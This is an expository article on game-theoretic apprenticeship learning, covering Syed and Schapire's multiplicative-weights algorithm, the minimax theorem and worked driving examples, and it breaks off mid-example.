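# Game-theoretic apprenticeship learning with multiplicative weights and linear programming

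## Learning from experts and solving zero-sum games before 2007

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, the learner, learns to perform a task by observing an expert. The learner does not know the reward, a numerical measure of performance, but aims to earn at least as much as the expert. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire recast the problem as a game in which the learner chooses how to behave and an imagined adversary chooses the reward. They drew on a 2004 framework for learning from demonstrations and a family of algorithms from the 1990s for playing repeated games.

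The reward is left unknown because people are bad at writing one down. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent by trial and error, needs a reward for every situation. Syed's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010), gives an example from a simulated three-lane highway, where the car should go as fast as it can without hitting anyone. Syed first awarded 10 points for each time step at high speed, 5 at medium speed and none at low speed, and subtracted 100 for a collision. The policy that maximised this total drove fast and hit nothing because it spent all its time off the road. After Syed added a penalty of 50 for leaving the road, the car stayed on it but crashed once every two seconds on average. Only the fourth set of rewards produced a driver that stayed on the road and hit no one, and it drove at medium speed. Each of these attempts could have killed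 someone if Syed had made it with a real car.

Expert demonstrations are often easier to obtain than good weights for a reward function. Most early methods used demonstrations to learn a direct mapping from states to the expert's actions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) started instead from the view that the reward function is the most compact and transferable description of a task. They asked what a learner can guarantee when it knows which features the reward depends on but not their weights.

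### Markov decision processes, policies and features

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states (in highway driving, the positions and speeds of all the cars) and a finite set of actions (such as steering left or speeding up). A transition function θ(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a starting distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. Each state s has a reward R(s). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future.

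The last component is the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so earlier rewards count more than later ones. Discounting also keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

A stationary policy π is a rule that gives action probabilities from the current state alone. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. The value of a policy is the discounted total that it earns on average:

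V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Richard Bellman proved that for any known reward, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. His value iteration and many later methods find such a policy without trying every deterministic policy, of which there are |A|^|S| for |S| states and |A| actions. Abbeel and Ng ran experiments on a 128 by 128 grid with four actions. The number of deterministic policies on that grid has nearly ten thousand digits, but an ordinary planner solves it easily once the reward is known.

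In apprenticeship learning, the learner is given k features of the state but not the reward function. The features are known functions φ₁, …, φₖ, such as whether the car in a driving task has just collided or is in the right-hand lane. The true reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. Abbeel and Ng used features between 0 and 1 and allowed weights of either sign, as long as their absolute values summed to at most 1.

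The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of the features under that policy, one number per feature. (Syed and Schapire call the name somewhat misleading, since it leaves out both the discounting and the adding up.) Their importance comes from one line of algebra:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The weights do not depend on time or chance, so they can be factored out of the expectation. Even if a policy is a table with thousands of rows, its k feature expectations determine its value for every choice of weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, even if they never take the same action in the same state.

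A mixed policy is a probability distribution over stationary policies. The learner draws one policy from it at the start and follows that policy throughout. A randomized stationary policy instead draws a new action at every step. On the highway, a learner with a mixed policy could toss a coin once and then keep to the left or right lane for the whole trip, whereas a stationary policy with even odds in every state would make it swerve between them. The feature expectations of a mixed policy are the weighted average of those of its components, so if the learner can reach two points in the k-dimensional space of feature expectations, it can reach every point on the line segment between them.

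When the reward is known, a mixture of policies cannot do better than the best policy in it, because the mixture's value is an average of the individual policies' values. Mixing is a useful hedge when the reward is unknown.

### What matching the expert guarantees

Abbeel and Ng set out to find a policy whose value comes within a small margin ε of the expert's, or exceeds it, under the true weights, without ever learning what those weights are. The expert need not be optimal. The learner sees only sample trajectories, the sequences of states that the expert passed through, and averages the discounted features along them to estimate μ(expert). It then looks for a policy whose feature expectations lie within distance ε of that estimate. If it succeeds (and setting aside the error in the estimate), the guarantee follows at once:

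|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ(expert))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the weights have total size at most 1, so their Euclidean length ‖w‖ is also at most 1. The computation never uses the true weights. Abbeel and Ng note that their method does not necessarily recover them either, although it solves an "inverse reinforcement learning" problem (guessing a reward from behaviour) at each step.

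To come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1−δ, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough, where k is the number of features. The approach is attractive because this bound doesn't depend on the number of states. In practice, the bound is very conservative. For the grid experiment, with 64 features and γ at 0.99, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories to come within 10 points of the expert, on a scale that runs to 100, with 95% probability. In the experiment, a handful of trajectories was enough to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than a learner needed if it copied the expert's action in each state it had seen. If the reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee still holds, with an extra loss proportional to the largest error in the fit.

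The absolute value signs are a problem because they bound the learner's lead over the expert, as well as its shortfall, by ε. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner will do almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation illustrates this, though they presented it as a success. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions above all) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible), and the learner reproduced every style. On the collision feature, the nasty demonstration scored 0.1167 and the learned policy 0.1332. In another style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic, scoring 0.0600 to the learned policy's 0.0542. Copying is correct if the demonstrator wants to hit cars, but if the demonstrator is merely a poor driver, the learner has acquired the poor driving too.

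Abbeel and Ng's method generates a list of candidate policies as it runs, and they suggested that a designer could inspect the list and choose one. The chosen policy may well beat the expert, but the improvement then comes from the designer's knowledge of good driving.

Under the same assumptions, no algorithm could have done better in the worst case. Suppose a policy collects more of some feature than the expert does. Since the weights may have either sign, the true reward could penalise that feature and ignore the rest, making the policy worse than the expert. If the policy collects less of the feature, it would be worse under a reward that favours only that feature. The largest lead over the expert that a learner can guarantee is therefore zero, which it achieves by matching the expert on every feature. To guarantee more, a learner has to know more about the weights, and in the 2007 game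 their signs are fixed in advance.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Reasoning about the worst case over something unknown is the ordinary business of game theory. In a zero-sum game between two players, whatever one loses the other gains. A matrix M with n rows and m columns describes the whole game: one player picks a row, the other picks a column without seeing that choice, and the entry where they meet is the row player's loss. The row player wants it small and the column player wants it large. Entries between 0 and 1 are enough for the theory, since any other game can be rescaled. Here is Rock, Paper, Scissors, with a draw worth one half:

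| Row player's loss | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Players may randomise. If the row player draws a row from a distribution p and the column player draws a column from a distribution q, the expected loss is pMq. A player who puts all the probability on one row or column plays a pure strategy.

A best response is the best strategy against a fixed choice by the other player. It can always be pure, because each column's expected payoff is fixed once p is, and no mixture of columns does better than the best single column. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the best response to an opponent who favours Scissors is to play Rock every time.

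Now suppose that the players move in turn. If the row player must announce p first, the column player can tailor a best response to it, and the row player can hold the loss down to min over p of max over q of pMq. If the column player announces first, the result is max over q of min over p of pMq. Going second looks like an advantage, and it certainly cannot hurt. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that it makes no difference:

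min over p, max over q, of pMq = max over q, min over p, of pMq = v∗

The common number v∗ is the value of the game. For Rock, Paper, Scissors it is ½, and each player secures it with equal odds on the three moves. (The player who goes second knows the other's distribution but not the move that will come out of it. Knowing the move would be a very different matter.)

Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear objective under linear constraints, can compute optimal strategies for both players. But Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, listed three situations in which it is little help. The matrix may be unknown, it may be too large for the linear program to be solved, or the opponent may not be a perfect adversary, in which case a player who prepares for one misses an easy gain. A player can't overcome these problems in a game played only once,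 but can learn if the game is repeated.

### The multiplicative-weights rule

Freund and Schapire set out the rule in that conference paper and in a journal article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). It generalises a method that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had devised for combining predictions. The row player keeps a positive weight Wₜ(i) on each row i, all equal at the start, and in round t plays row i with probability pₜ(i), its share of the total weight. The opponent answers with a strategy qₜ. The row player then observes M(i, qₜ), the loss that each row would have suffered against qₜ, and updates every weight:

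Wₜ₊₁(i) = Wₜ(i) · β^M(i, qₜ)

Here β is below 1, so the probabilities of rows that would have lost a lot shrink relative to those of rows that would have lost little. For a match of T rounds, Freund and Schapire set β to 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / T)). In Rock, Paper, Scissors over 100 rounds, β is about 0.87. If the opponent opens with Paper, the row player's probabilities for Rock, Paper and Scissors shift slightly towards Scissors, which would have won, going from a third each to roughly 31%, 33% and 36%.

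The measure of success is regret: how much worse the sequence of choices did than the best single strategy in hindsight. Freund and Schapire proved that the rule's average regret over T rounds is at most

Δ = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T

whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent sees pₜ before choosing qₜ. With three rows the bound is about 0.16 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000. The number of rows enters only through its logarithm, so with a thousand rows the bound after 10,000 rounds is still only 0.038.

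The proof, which Syed's thesis also sets out, is short enough to give in outline. Fix any strategy p to compare against, and measure how far the current strategy is from it by the relative entropy RE(p‖pₜ) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/pₜ(i)). Substituting the update rule shows that one round changes this distance by at most

ln(1/β) · pMqₜ − (1−β) · pₜMqₜ

So whenever the player does much worse than p would have done, the player's strategy moves towards p. The distance starts at no more than ln n, because the initial odds are equal, and it can never fall below zero. Adding up all T rounds therefore gives

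(1−β) Σ pₜMqₜ ≤ ln(1/β) Σ pMqₜ + ln n

If x = √(2 ln n / T), then β = 1/(1+x). Because ln(1/β) ≤ (1−β²)/(2β), dividing through by (1−β)T shows that the player's average loss is at most (1 + x/2) times that of p, plus (1 + 1/x)(ln n)/T. Losses never exceed 1 and (ln n)/T = x²/2, so the player's average loss exceeds p's by at most x + (ln n)/T, which is Δ.

A bound on regret may look like a modest thing to have, as it only compares the player with fixed strategies. Yet it is enough to solve the game. Let the row player follow the rule while the column player answers each pₜ with a best response qₜ, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of their strategies over the T rounds. Then:

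v∗ ≤ max over q of p̄Mq ≤ (1/T) Σ pₜMqₜ ≤ min over p of pMq̄ + Δ ≤ v∗ + Δ

The first and last steps follow from the definition of v∗. The second holds because a column player who must use one q against the average p̄ does no better than one who picks the best qₜ for each pₜ. The third is the regret bound. The chain shows that p̄ never loses more than v∗ + Δ against any opponent and q̄ never gains less than v∗ − Δ, so both are optimal up to Δ, which goes to zero as T grows. Without the two outer steps, the same chain also proves von Neumann's theorem, because it shows that the theorem's two sides differ by at most Δ for every T.

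The guarantee applies to the average strategies, not to those of the final round. Each qₜ can be a single column, in which case q̄ mixes at most T columns, however many the matrix has.

The rule therefore suits games with few rows and many columns. The row player stores n weights and needs n losses each round, and the columns matter only when the column player computes a best response. If some outside procedure can do that quickly, nobody has to write the matrix down, and the number of columns can be huge or even infinite. Syed compares the rule with two alternatives. Linear programming needs time and memory that grow with the full size of the matrix, n times m. Fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s in which both players keep giving best responses to each other's past averages, also avoids the matrix, but it needs a fast way to compute best responses for both players, and the classical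 proof that it converges gives no rate. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey by Sanjeev Arora, Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale, describes multiplicative weights as a soft version of fictitious play.

A planning problem can be written as a game in which each deterministic policy is a column. There are far too many policies to list, but a best response to a fixed reward is an optimal policy for that reward, which value iteration can find.

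### Planning against an adversary who sets the costs

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) had already put policies into a game matrix. It considers a robot that must cross a mapped building while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden sensors. The robot knows what a sensor in any position would see, but not where the sensors are. Each possible sensor placement defines a cost for every state and action, so the robot faces a Markov decision process with known dynamics and a finite set of possible cost functions. It must commit to a policy, possibly a random one, that keeps the expected cost low in the worst case. The rows of the matrix are the robot's deterministic policies, and the columns are the opponent's cost functions.

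The robot in this model cannot notice that a sensor has seen it and change course. McMahan and colleagues called this their most limiting assumption, but also the one that makes the problem tractable. If the robot could learn about the costs along the way, it would have to plan how to gather information, which is a much harder problem. Without such observations, a single linear program solves the game exactly. Its unknowns are the expected visits to each state-action pair, and it is slow to solve on a large map.

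Their faster method is called the double-oracle algorithm because it uses a best-response procedure, or oracle, for each side. It starts with one policy and one cost function. In each round, it solves the small game made up of the policies and cost functions collected so far, for example by linear programming. It then finds, from the full game, the robot's best policy against the opponent's current mixture and the worst cost function for the robot's current mixture, and adds both to the collection. The robot's best response also gives a lower bound on the value of the full game, and the opponent's gives an upper bound. When the bounds meet, neither side can gain by going outside the small game, so the small game's solution is optimal for the full one.

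On a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, cut into 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible sensor placements, the direct linear program took 56.8 seconds and the double-oracle algorithm took 1.9. With 135 by 113 cells and 92 placements, the times were 8,713 seconds and 18.3 seconds. Part of that larger gap arose because the linear-programming software was running short of memory on a machine with 512 megabytes. The smaller cases, where the double-oracle algorithm was 12 to 30 times faster, are a fairer guide. The algorithm is faster because the robot's oracle is a shortest-path search, which is much quicker than a general solver, and because most policies, such as paths that go round in circles, never enter the calculation.

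Their convergence proof does not guarantee the speed seen in these timings. It relies only on the matrix being finite, so in the worst case the algorithm collects every row and column and is slower than solving the game directly. In practice it stopped after 14 to 47 rounds. Multiplicative weights has a limit on the number of rounds that is known in advance, but its answer is only approximately optimal.

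McMahan and colleagues also saw that the adversary could represent a set of preferences rather than an actual opponent. They imagined a contest in which three judges score welding robots, one for speed, one for power consumption and one for precision, and any judge can eliminate an entrant. Each judge's preference becomes a cost function, and the algorithm finds the policy that maximizes the lowest score from any judge. The contest has no expert, and the scores are absolute. Syed and Schapire use features in place of the judges and measure each score relative to the expert's.

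## The 2007 game between learner and reward weights, and when the learner beats the expert

Syed and Schapire kept Abbeel and Ng's setting, with its known features and unknown weights, but allowed fewer possible weights. In their game no weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. The reward in a driving task might put a weight of 0.3 on safety and 0.7 on speed, but it cannot penalise either. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which of two policies is better. The ban on negative weights is a real assumption, and it is what allows the learner to do more than imitate. (The features themselves may run from −1 to 1, so a harmful quantity can still enter with a minus sign.)

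### The objective and the game matrix

For given weights w, the learner's lead over the expert is w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(expert), where ψ is the learner's mixed policy. The learner does not know w, so it looks for the policy whose lead is largest under the least favourable weights:

v∗ = max over ψ, min over w, of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(expert)]

A policy that attains this maximum is a maximin policy. The game value v∗ is the largest lead that any policy can guarantee, whatever the weights are.

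Non-negative numbers that sum to 1 can also serve as a mixed strategy, and Syed and Schapire chose the range of the weights for this reason. The adversary mixes over features while the learner mixes over deterministic policies. The game matrix G therefore has k rows, one per feature, and one column for each deterministic policy. The entry in row i and column j is the lead of policy j on feature i:

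G(i, j) = μⱼ(i) − μ_expert(i)

When the adversary plays w and the learner plays ψ, the average entry wGψ is exactly the learner's lead.

A pure strategy for the adversary is a reward that consists of a single feature. Because a best response can always be pure, the worst weights against a given policy can put all the weight on the feature where that policy's lead over the expert is smallest. Finding the worst case therefore takes only k comparisons, even though there are infinitely many possible weights. A maximin policy makes its smallest lead on any feature as large as possible.

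### Why the guaranteed lead is never negative

The guarantee is useful only if v∗ cannot fall below zero. Copying the expert would give the learner a lead of exactly zero, but the expert's policy may not be among the learner's options, because the columns of G contain only deterministic policies and the expert may randomise at every step.

Syed and Schapire closed this gap with von Neumann's theorem, which allows the two players to move in the opposite order without changing the value:

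v∗ = min over w, max over ψ, of wGψ

If the adversary commits to its weights first, the reward is fixed and the learner faces an ordinary planning problem, which has an optimal deterministic policy. That policy earns at least as much as the expert. This is true for every w the adversary could announce, so v∗ ≥ 0.

In the reversed formula, the inner maximum for fixed weights is the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal under the reward they define. So v∗ is the expert's smallest shortfall over all allowed rewards, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for at least one of them. The original order of play shows that v∗ is positive exactly when some mixed policy beats the expert on every feature. Such a policy therefore exists exactly when the expert is not optimal for any allowed reward.

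If the game's value is zero, the learner has no guaranteed lead over the expert, but it may still do better if the true reward weights are more favorable to it than the worst-case weights.

### A worked example with four driving styles

Suppose a driving task has a single state, and the driver chooses one of four styles at every step. Each style has a score on two features, safety and speed. The discount factor is 0.9, so using the same style at every step earns a total of ten times its per-step score. The expert always drives erratically.

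| Style | Safety | Speed | Lead on safety | Lead on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Erratic (expert) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With one state, there are only four deterministic policies. Transposing the last two columns of the table and multiplying by ten gives the game matrix.

No single style beats the expert on both features. Careful and balanced driving are slower than the expert's, and fast driving is no safer. The best lead that a learner restricted to one style could guarantee is zero, which it gets by always driving fast.

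The learner does better by mixing the two policies. If it picks balanced with probability p and fast otherwise, its lead over the expert per step is 0.5p on safety and 0.2 − 0.3p on speed. The first lead rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/4. The policy of 1/4 balanced and 3/4 fast scores (0.225, 0.825) per step, which is 0.125 above the expert on each feature.

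We can check that no other policy guarantees more by finding the adversary's best weights, which make the learner indifferent between balanced and fast driving. With weight w on safety, balanced driving leads by 0.6w − 0.1 and fast driving by 0.2 − 0.2w, and these are equal at w = 3/8. Under the weights (3/8, 5/8), both lead by 0.125, erratic driving has a lead of 0, and careful driving trails by 0.075. No mixture of the four can lead by more than 0.125, so this is the value per step, and v∗ = 1.25 in total.

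The solution can be seen on a graph with safety on one axis and speed on the other, where the expert is the point (0.1, 0.7). From there, the learner can move 0.125 in the direction that improves both features equally before it reaches the edge of what is achievable, which is the line from balanced to fast. The adversary's weights are perpendicular to that line.

The lead of 1.25 is an average over the lottery at the start. If only speed matters, the learner finishes 2 ahead of the expert when it draws fast, but 1 behind when it draws balanced, which happens a quarter of the time.

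### What the learner must know about the features

The learner beats the expert here because the designer has specified that safety and speed are both good. Syed defines this to mean that if one state scores at least as high as another on every feature, its reward must be at least as high too, whatever the weights. A feature that increases with the number of crashes would break this rule, so the designer has to negate it before using it in the game.

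This is much less than knowing the reward. Syed's failed highway rewards had the right signs but lacked a feature or had badly balanced numbers. The game removes the problem of balance, since nobody has to say how much speed is worth one collision. It does not protect a designer who leaves out a feature that matters, because the adversary can only put weight on the features in the list.

A wrong sign can turn the guaranteed lead into a loss. Suppose that speed is in truth bad, and that the true weights are 0.25 on safety and −0.75 on speed. The maximin policy then scores

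0.25 × 0.225 − 0.75 × 0.825 = −0.5625

per step, while the expert scores −0.5. In total the learner finishes 0.625 behind an expert that it was supposed to beat by 1.25. Because its leads on the two features are equal in this example, it falls behind whenever the penalty on speed is larger than the weight on safety. The damage can be much greater in other problems. Only the smallest lead of a maximin policy equals v∗, and the policy may be far ahead of the expert on the very feature whose sign is wrong.

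*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the general rule that preparing for the worst reward in some class protects the learner only if the true reward belongs to that class. The class in the 2007 game excludes rewards with negative weights.

Some quantities have no fixed sign. For example, passengers may like speed up to the legal limit and dislike it beyond that. Neither speed nor its negative is then a suitable feature, so the designer would need something like one feature for speed up to the limit and another for exceeding it.

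### Features of unknown sign

A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negation. A positive weight on the negation has the same effect as a negative weight on the original. This protects against assuming the wrong sign, but removes the chance to improve on the expert.

Syed's thesis proves that if features i and j are negatives of each other in every state, a maximin policy must match the expert's expectations on both. Any lead the learner has on feature i is an equal deficit on feature j. But a maximin policy cannot trail the expert on any feature, because the adversary would put all the weight there and make the value negative, and v∗ is never negative. The leads on i and j are therefore both at least zero and add up to zero, so both are zero. This makes the learner's smallest lead zero, so v∗ is also zero.

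A single doubtful sign thus eliminates the guaranteed lead, even if the learner knows the signs of all the other features. In the driving example, suppose the designer is sure about safety and adds a negated copy of speed. The learner must now match the expert's speed of 0.7 per step. It can do this by mixing 2/3 balanced and 1/3 fast driving, which scores about 0.43 on safety against the expert's 0.1, or by driving erratically all the time. Both are maximin policies with a value of zero, because the adversary can put all the weight on speed, where neither has a lead. The objective does not favor the safer policy, a weakness that matters when different algorithms solve the same game.

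If the designer negates safety too, the learner must score exactly (0.1, 0.7), and the only policy that does so is to drive erratically forever.

Syed and Schapire also reproduced all the rewards in Abbeel and Ng's setting by replacing the features (f₁, …, fₖ) with (f₁, …, fₖ, −f₁, …, −fₖ, 0). The final zero feature takes up any leftover weight. With these 2k + 1 features, the game value is zero and the learner imitates the expert, as in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method. Syed and Schapire therefore recommended including both a feature and its negative when the feature's relation to the reward is uncertain, and only one of them when it is known.

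Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, reached the same conclusion without extra features. With weights of either sign, a policy's worst-case lead is

−max over i of |μ_ψ(i) − μ_expert(i)|

This is zero at best, when the learner matches the expert.

The number and kind of features therefore reflect how much the learner knows in advance. At one extreme, if there is a single feature of known sign, that feature is the reward up to a constant factor, and the learner can plan for it and ignore the expert. At the other extreme, Syed considers one feature for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, along with the negative of each feature. These features can express any reward function on the states, up to scale, so they encode no knowledge about it, and the learner has to visit every state as often as the expert does.

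### The game without an expert

If there are no demonstrations, the learner can still prepare for the worst weights. Syed and Schapire drop the expert's term from the objective:

max over ψ, min over w, of w·μ(ψ)

The maximin policy now has the highest possible score on its own worst feature. Syed calls it the "maximally conservative" policy. In the driving simulator, it drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

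In the four-style example, the solution is to always drive in the balanced style, which earns 0.6 per step, or 6 in total, under any weights. No policy can guarantee more, because every other style scores 0.5 or less when safety and speed have equal weights. Balanced driving is a sensible compromise, but it isn't guaranteed to match the erratic expert, who earns 7 in total when only speed matters.

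Dropping the expert amounts to playing against an imaginary expert that scores zero on every feature, so the result depends on where zero lies. Suppose that the designer records speed relative to some reference, which lowers every speed score by 0.5. Nothing about the road or the cars has changed, but the maximin policy switches from always balanced to 3/8 balanced and 5/8 fast. With a real expert in the game the shift would have no effect, because it lowers the learner's total and the expert's by the same amount. (Multiplying a feature by a constant, as in a change from miles to kilometres, can matter even with an expert.)

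Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues met this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) when they planned for the worst of several plausible rewards. In their example, a planner chooses between two actions, and the designer happens to set all the features of the second to zero. A worst-case planner will then choose the second action unless the first is better under every plausible reward. They conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point. They tried three reference points in a small grid world, and the average features from the training environment worked best, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. An observed expert is a natural reference point.

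### Whether to plan for the worst case

Syed and Schapire argue that maximising for the worst case is appropriate because the true weights are unknown. Syed's thesis adds the usual argument from game theory that a player who assumes a perfect opponent runs no risk of being too optimistic. The approach also doesn't require anyone to supply probabilities over rewards.

Researchers still plan against worst-case reward weights. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the Linear Max-Min method trains a traffic policy by alternating between improving the policy and computing the worst reward for it. The reward weights cover velocity, acceleration and headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. The method's convergence result guarantees only a policy that small changes would hardly improve, which is weaker than solving the game.

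One objection to the maximin policy is that nobody picks the true reward in order to hurt the learner. In the driving example, suppose that every split of the weight between safety and speed is equally likely. Balanced driving then leads the expert by 2 on average, against 1.25 for the maximin policy, and it beats the maximin policy for five-eighths of the possible splits. It falls behind the expert only if safety has less than a sixth of the weight. A learner that insists on the guarantee gives up more than a third of the average lead to cover the case where safety has so little weight.

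Several groups have found worst-case planning too cautious for this reason. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) write in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that it can be overly pessimistic. Brown and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things in case they are lava will also avoid a pot of gold.

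These examples count most against a planner without an expert. When the game includes an expert, staying put is not safe, because a car that refuses to merge would score worse than a human driver on any feature that measures progress. The learner may miss the pot of gold, but it will not do worse than the expert as long as the features and their signs are right.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, also criticise maximin policies as conservative. They propose minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best policy for each possible reward and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The 2007 objective has a similar form, but compares the learner with the expert instead of the best policy. In the driving example, minimax regret selects balanced driving, which is never more than 3 behind the best policy for any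 weights. The 2007 policy can be up to 6.75 behind, if only safety matters. But the 2007 policy, averaged over its lottery, never does worse than the expert, as balanced driving can. If the learner is to replace a human driver, doing worse than that driver may well be the outcome to avoid, which would make the 2007 standard the better one.

Brown and colleagues make the more specific objection that the adversary may choose a reward that contradicts the demonstrations. In the example, it may put all the weight on safety, although the expert's safety score is the lowest available. Anyone who believed the expert was a competent driver would reject that reward, but the 2007 game uses the demonstrations only as the standard to beat, not as evidence about the weights.

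Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, instead use the expert's behaviour as evidence about the reward. They allow only weights under which the expert is within a margin ε of optimal, and maximise the learner's absolute score under the worst of these. Their example has two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. The 2007 objective keeps the learner on the top route, because any use of the bottom one would put it behind the expert under the first reward. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, so Huang and colleagues' learner takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90.

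Their method depends on the expert being nearly as good as ε implies. The erratic driver falls at least 1.25 short of optimal under all the weights that the 2007 game allows, so an ε below 1.25 would rule out all of them. In general, none of the game's rewards is consistent with the demonstrations when ε is below v∗, the expert's smallest shortfall. The guaranteed improvement is largest when the expert is poor, which is also when the expert's choices are least useful as evidence about the reward. Syed and Schapire don't infer the reward from the demonstrations, which wastes information if the expert is good but is prudent if the expert is bad.

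Brown and colleagues also tested the worst-case approach, using the linear program that Syed, Michael Bowling and Schapire published in 2008 for solving the same game. On a small grid with white and red cells, they gave it a single demonstration that avoided red. The resulting policy also avoided red, but trying to match the demonstration's feature counts made it highly random, and it did not always finish quickly. Their own method, which balances average and bad outcomes over a distribution of likely rewards, did better in both respects. The comparison is only weak evidence about the game with known signs, because Brown and colleagues had changed the program to allow weights of either sign, which makes it imitate the demonstrator. They also scored the policies on rewards from the same distribution that their own method takes as input.

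Even when the signs are right, a maximin policy can miss easy gains when the opponent makes a mistake, as Freund and Schapire noted and Syed's thesis stresses. In apprenticeship learning, the opponent makes a "mistake" whenever the true reward differs from the worst one, as one would expect it to. Two policies can guarantee the same lead and still earn very different amounts under such a reward.

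## The 2007 multiplicative-weights algorithm, its guarantee and its first test

Finding a maximin policy in the four-style example takes a few lines of algebra, but a realistic game matrix has far too many columns to list. It has few rows, though, and this shape suits multiplicative weights. In Syed and Schapire's algorithm, the adversary uses the multiplicative-weights rule to set weights on the k features, and the learner responds to each choice of weights with an optimal policy for them. They named the algorithm MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning.

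### MWAL line by line

The algorithm takes the Markov decision process without its reward function, the features, m expert trajectories and a number of rounds T, which the user fixes in advance.

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations μ_E by adding up the discounted features along each trajectory and averaging over the trajectories.
2. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) and give every feature the weight W(i) = 1.
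3. Divide the weights by their sum to get w, and find an optimal policy for the reward R(s) = w·φ(s).
4. Compute that policy's feature expectations μ.
5. Multiply each W(i) by β^x(i), where x(i) = ((1−γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until T rounds are complete.
7. Return the mixed policy that draws one of the T policies at the start, each with probability 1/T.

The expert's score does not affect step 3, because subtracting it from every policy's score leaves their order unchanged. It matters only in step 5, where the adversary compares the learner with the expert on each feature. Since β is below 1, a feature's weight shrinks most where the learner's lead is largest. The next policy is therefore chosen for a reward that emphasizes the features earlier policies neglected.

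The formula for x(i) rescales the losses because the regret bound for multiplicative weights assumes they lie between 0 and 1. Each feature lies between −1 and 1, so its discounted total lies between −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ turns the total into a per-step figure between −1 and 1. The difference between two such figures lies between −2 and 2, so adding 2 and dividing by 4 puts it between 0 and 1. Adding 2 has no other effect, since it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in step 3. Dividing by 4 makes the adversary's steps smaller, so the algorithm needs more rounds.

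β controls how quickly the adversary changes its weights. If β is very close to 1, the weights hardly move and the adversary spends many rounds on poor choices, but if β is much lower, the adversary overreacts to the latest policy. The formula balances these two problems for a given number of rounds, T. With two features, β is 0.895 for 100 rounds and 0.964 for 1,000.

Each round requires solving one planning problem and evaluating one policy (an exact evaluation means solving k systems of linear equations). The work for both grows with the number of states and actions, not with the number of policies, and any existing planner can solve the planning problem. Solving T planning problems, one per round, is still a lot of work. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, call this need for repeated planning the main practical limitation of both MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's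 2004 method.

### The driving example, round by round

In the four-style example γ is 0.9, so the erratic expert's feature expectations are 1 for safety and 7 for speed. In the first round the two features have equal weight. Under that reward, balanced driving earns 0.6 per step, careful and fast driving each earn 0.5, and erratic driving earns 0.4. The learner therefore chooses balanced driving, whose feature expectations are both 6. This puts it 5 ahead of the expert on safety and 1 behind on speed, which gives rescaled leads of 0.625 and 0.475. With T = 100, the adversary multiplies the weight on safety by β^0.625 = 0.933 and the weight on speed by β^0.475 = 0.949. Dividing the new weights by their sum gives 0.496 for safety and 0.504 for speed.

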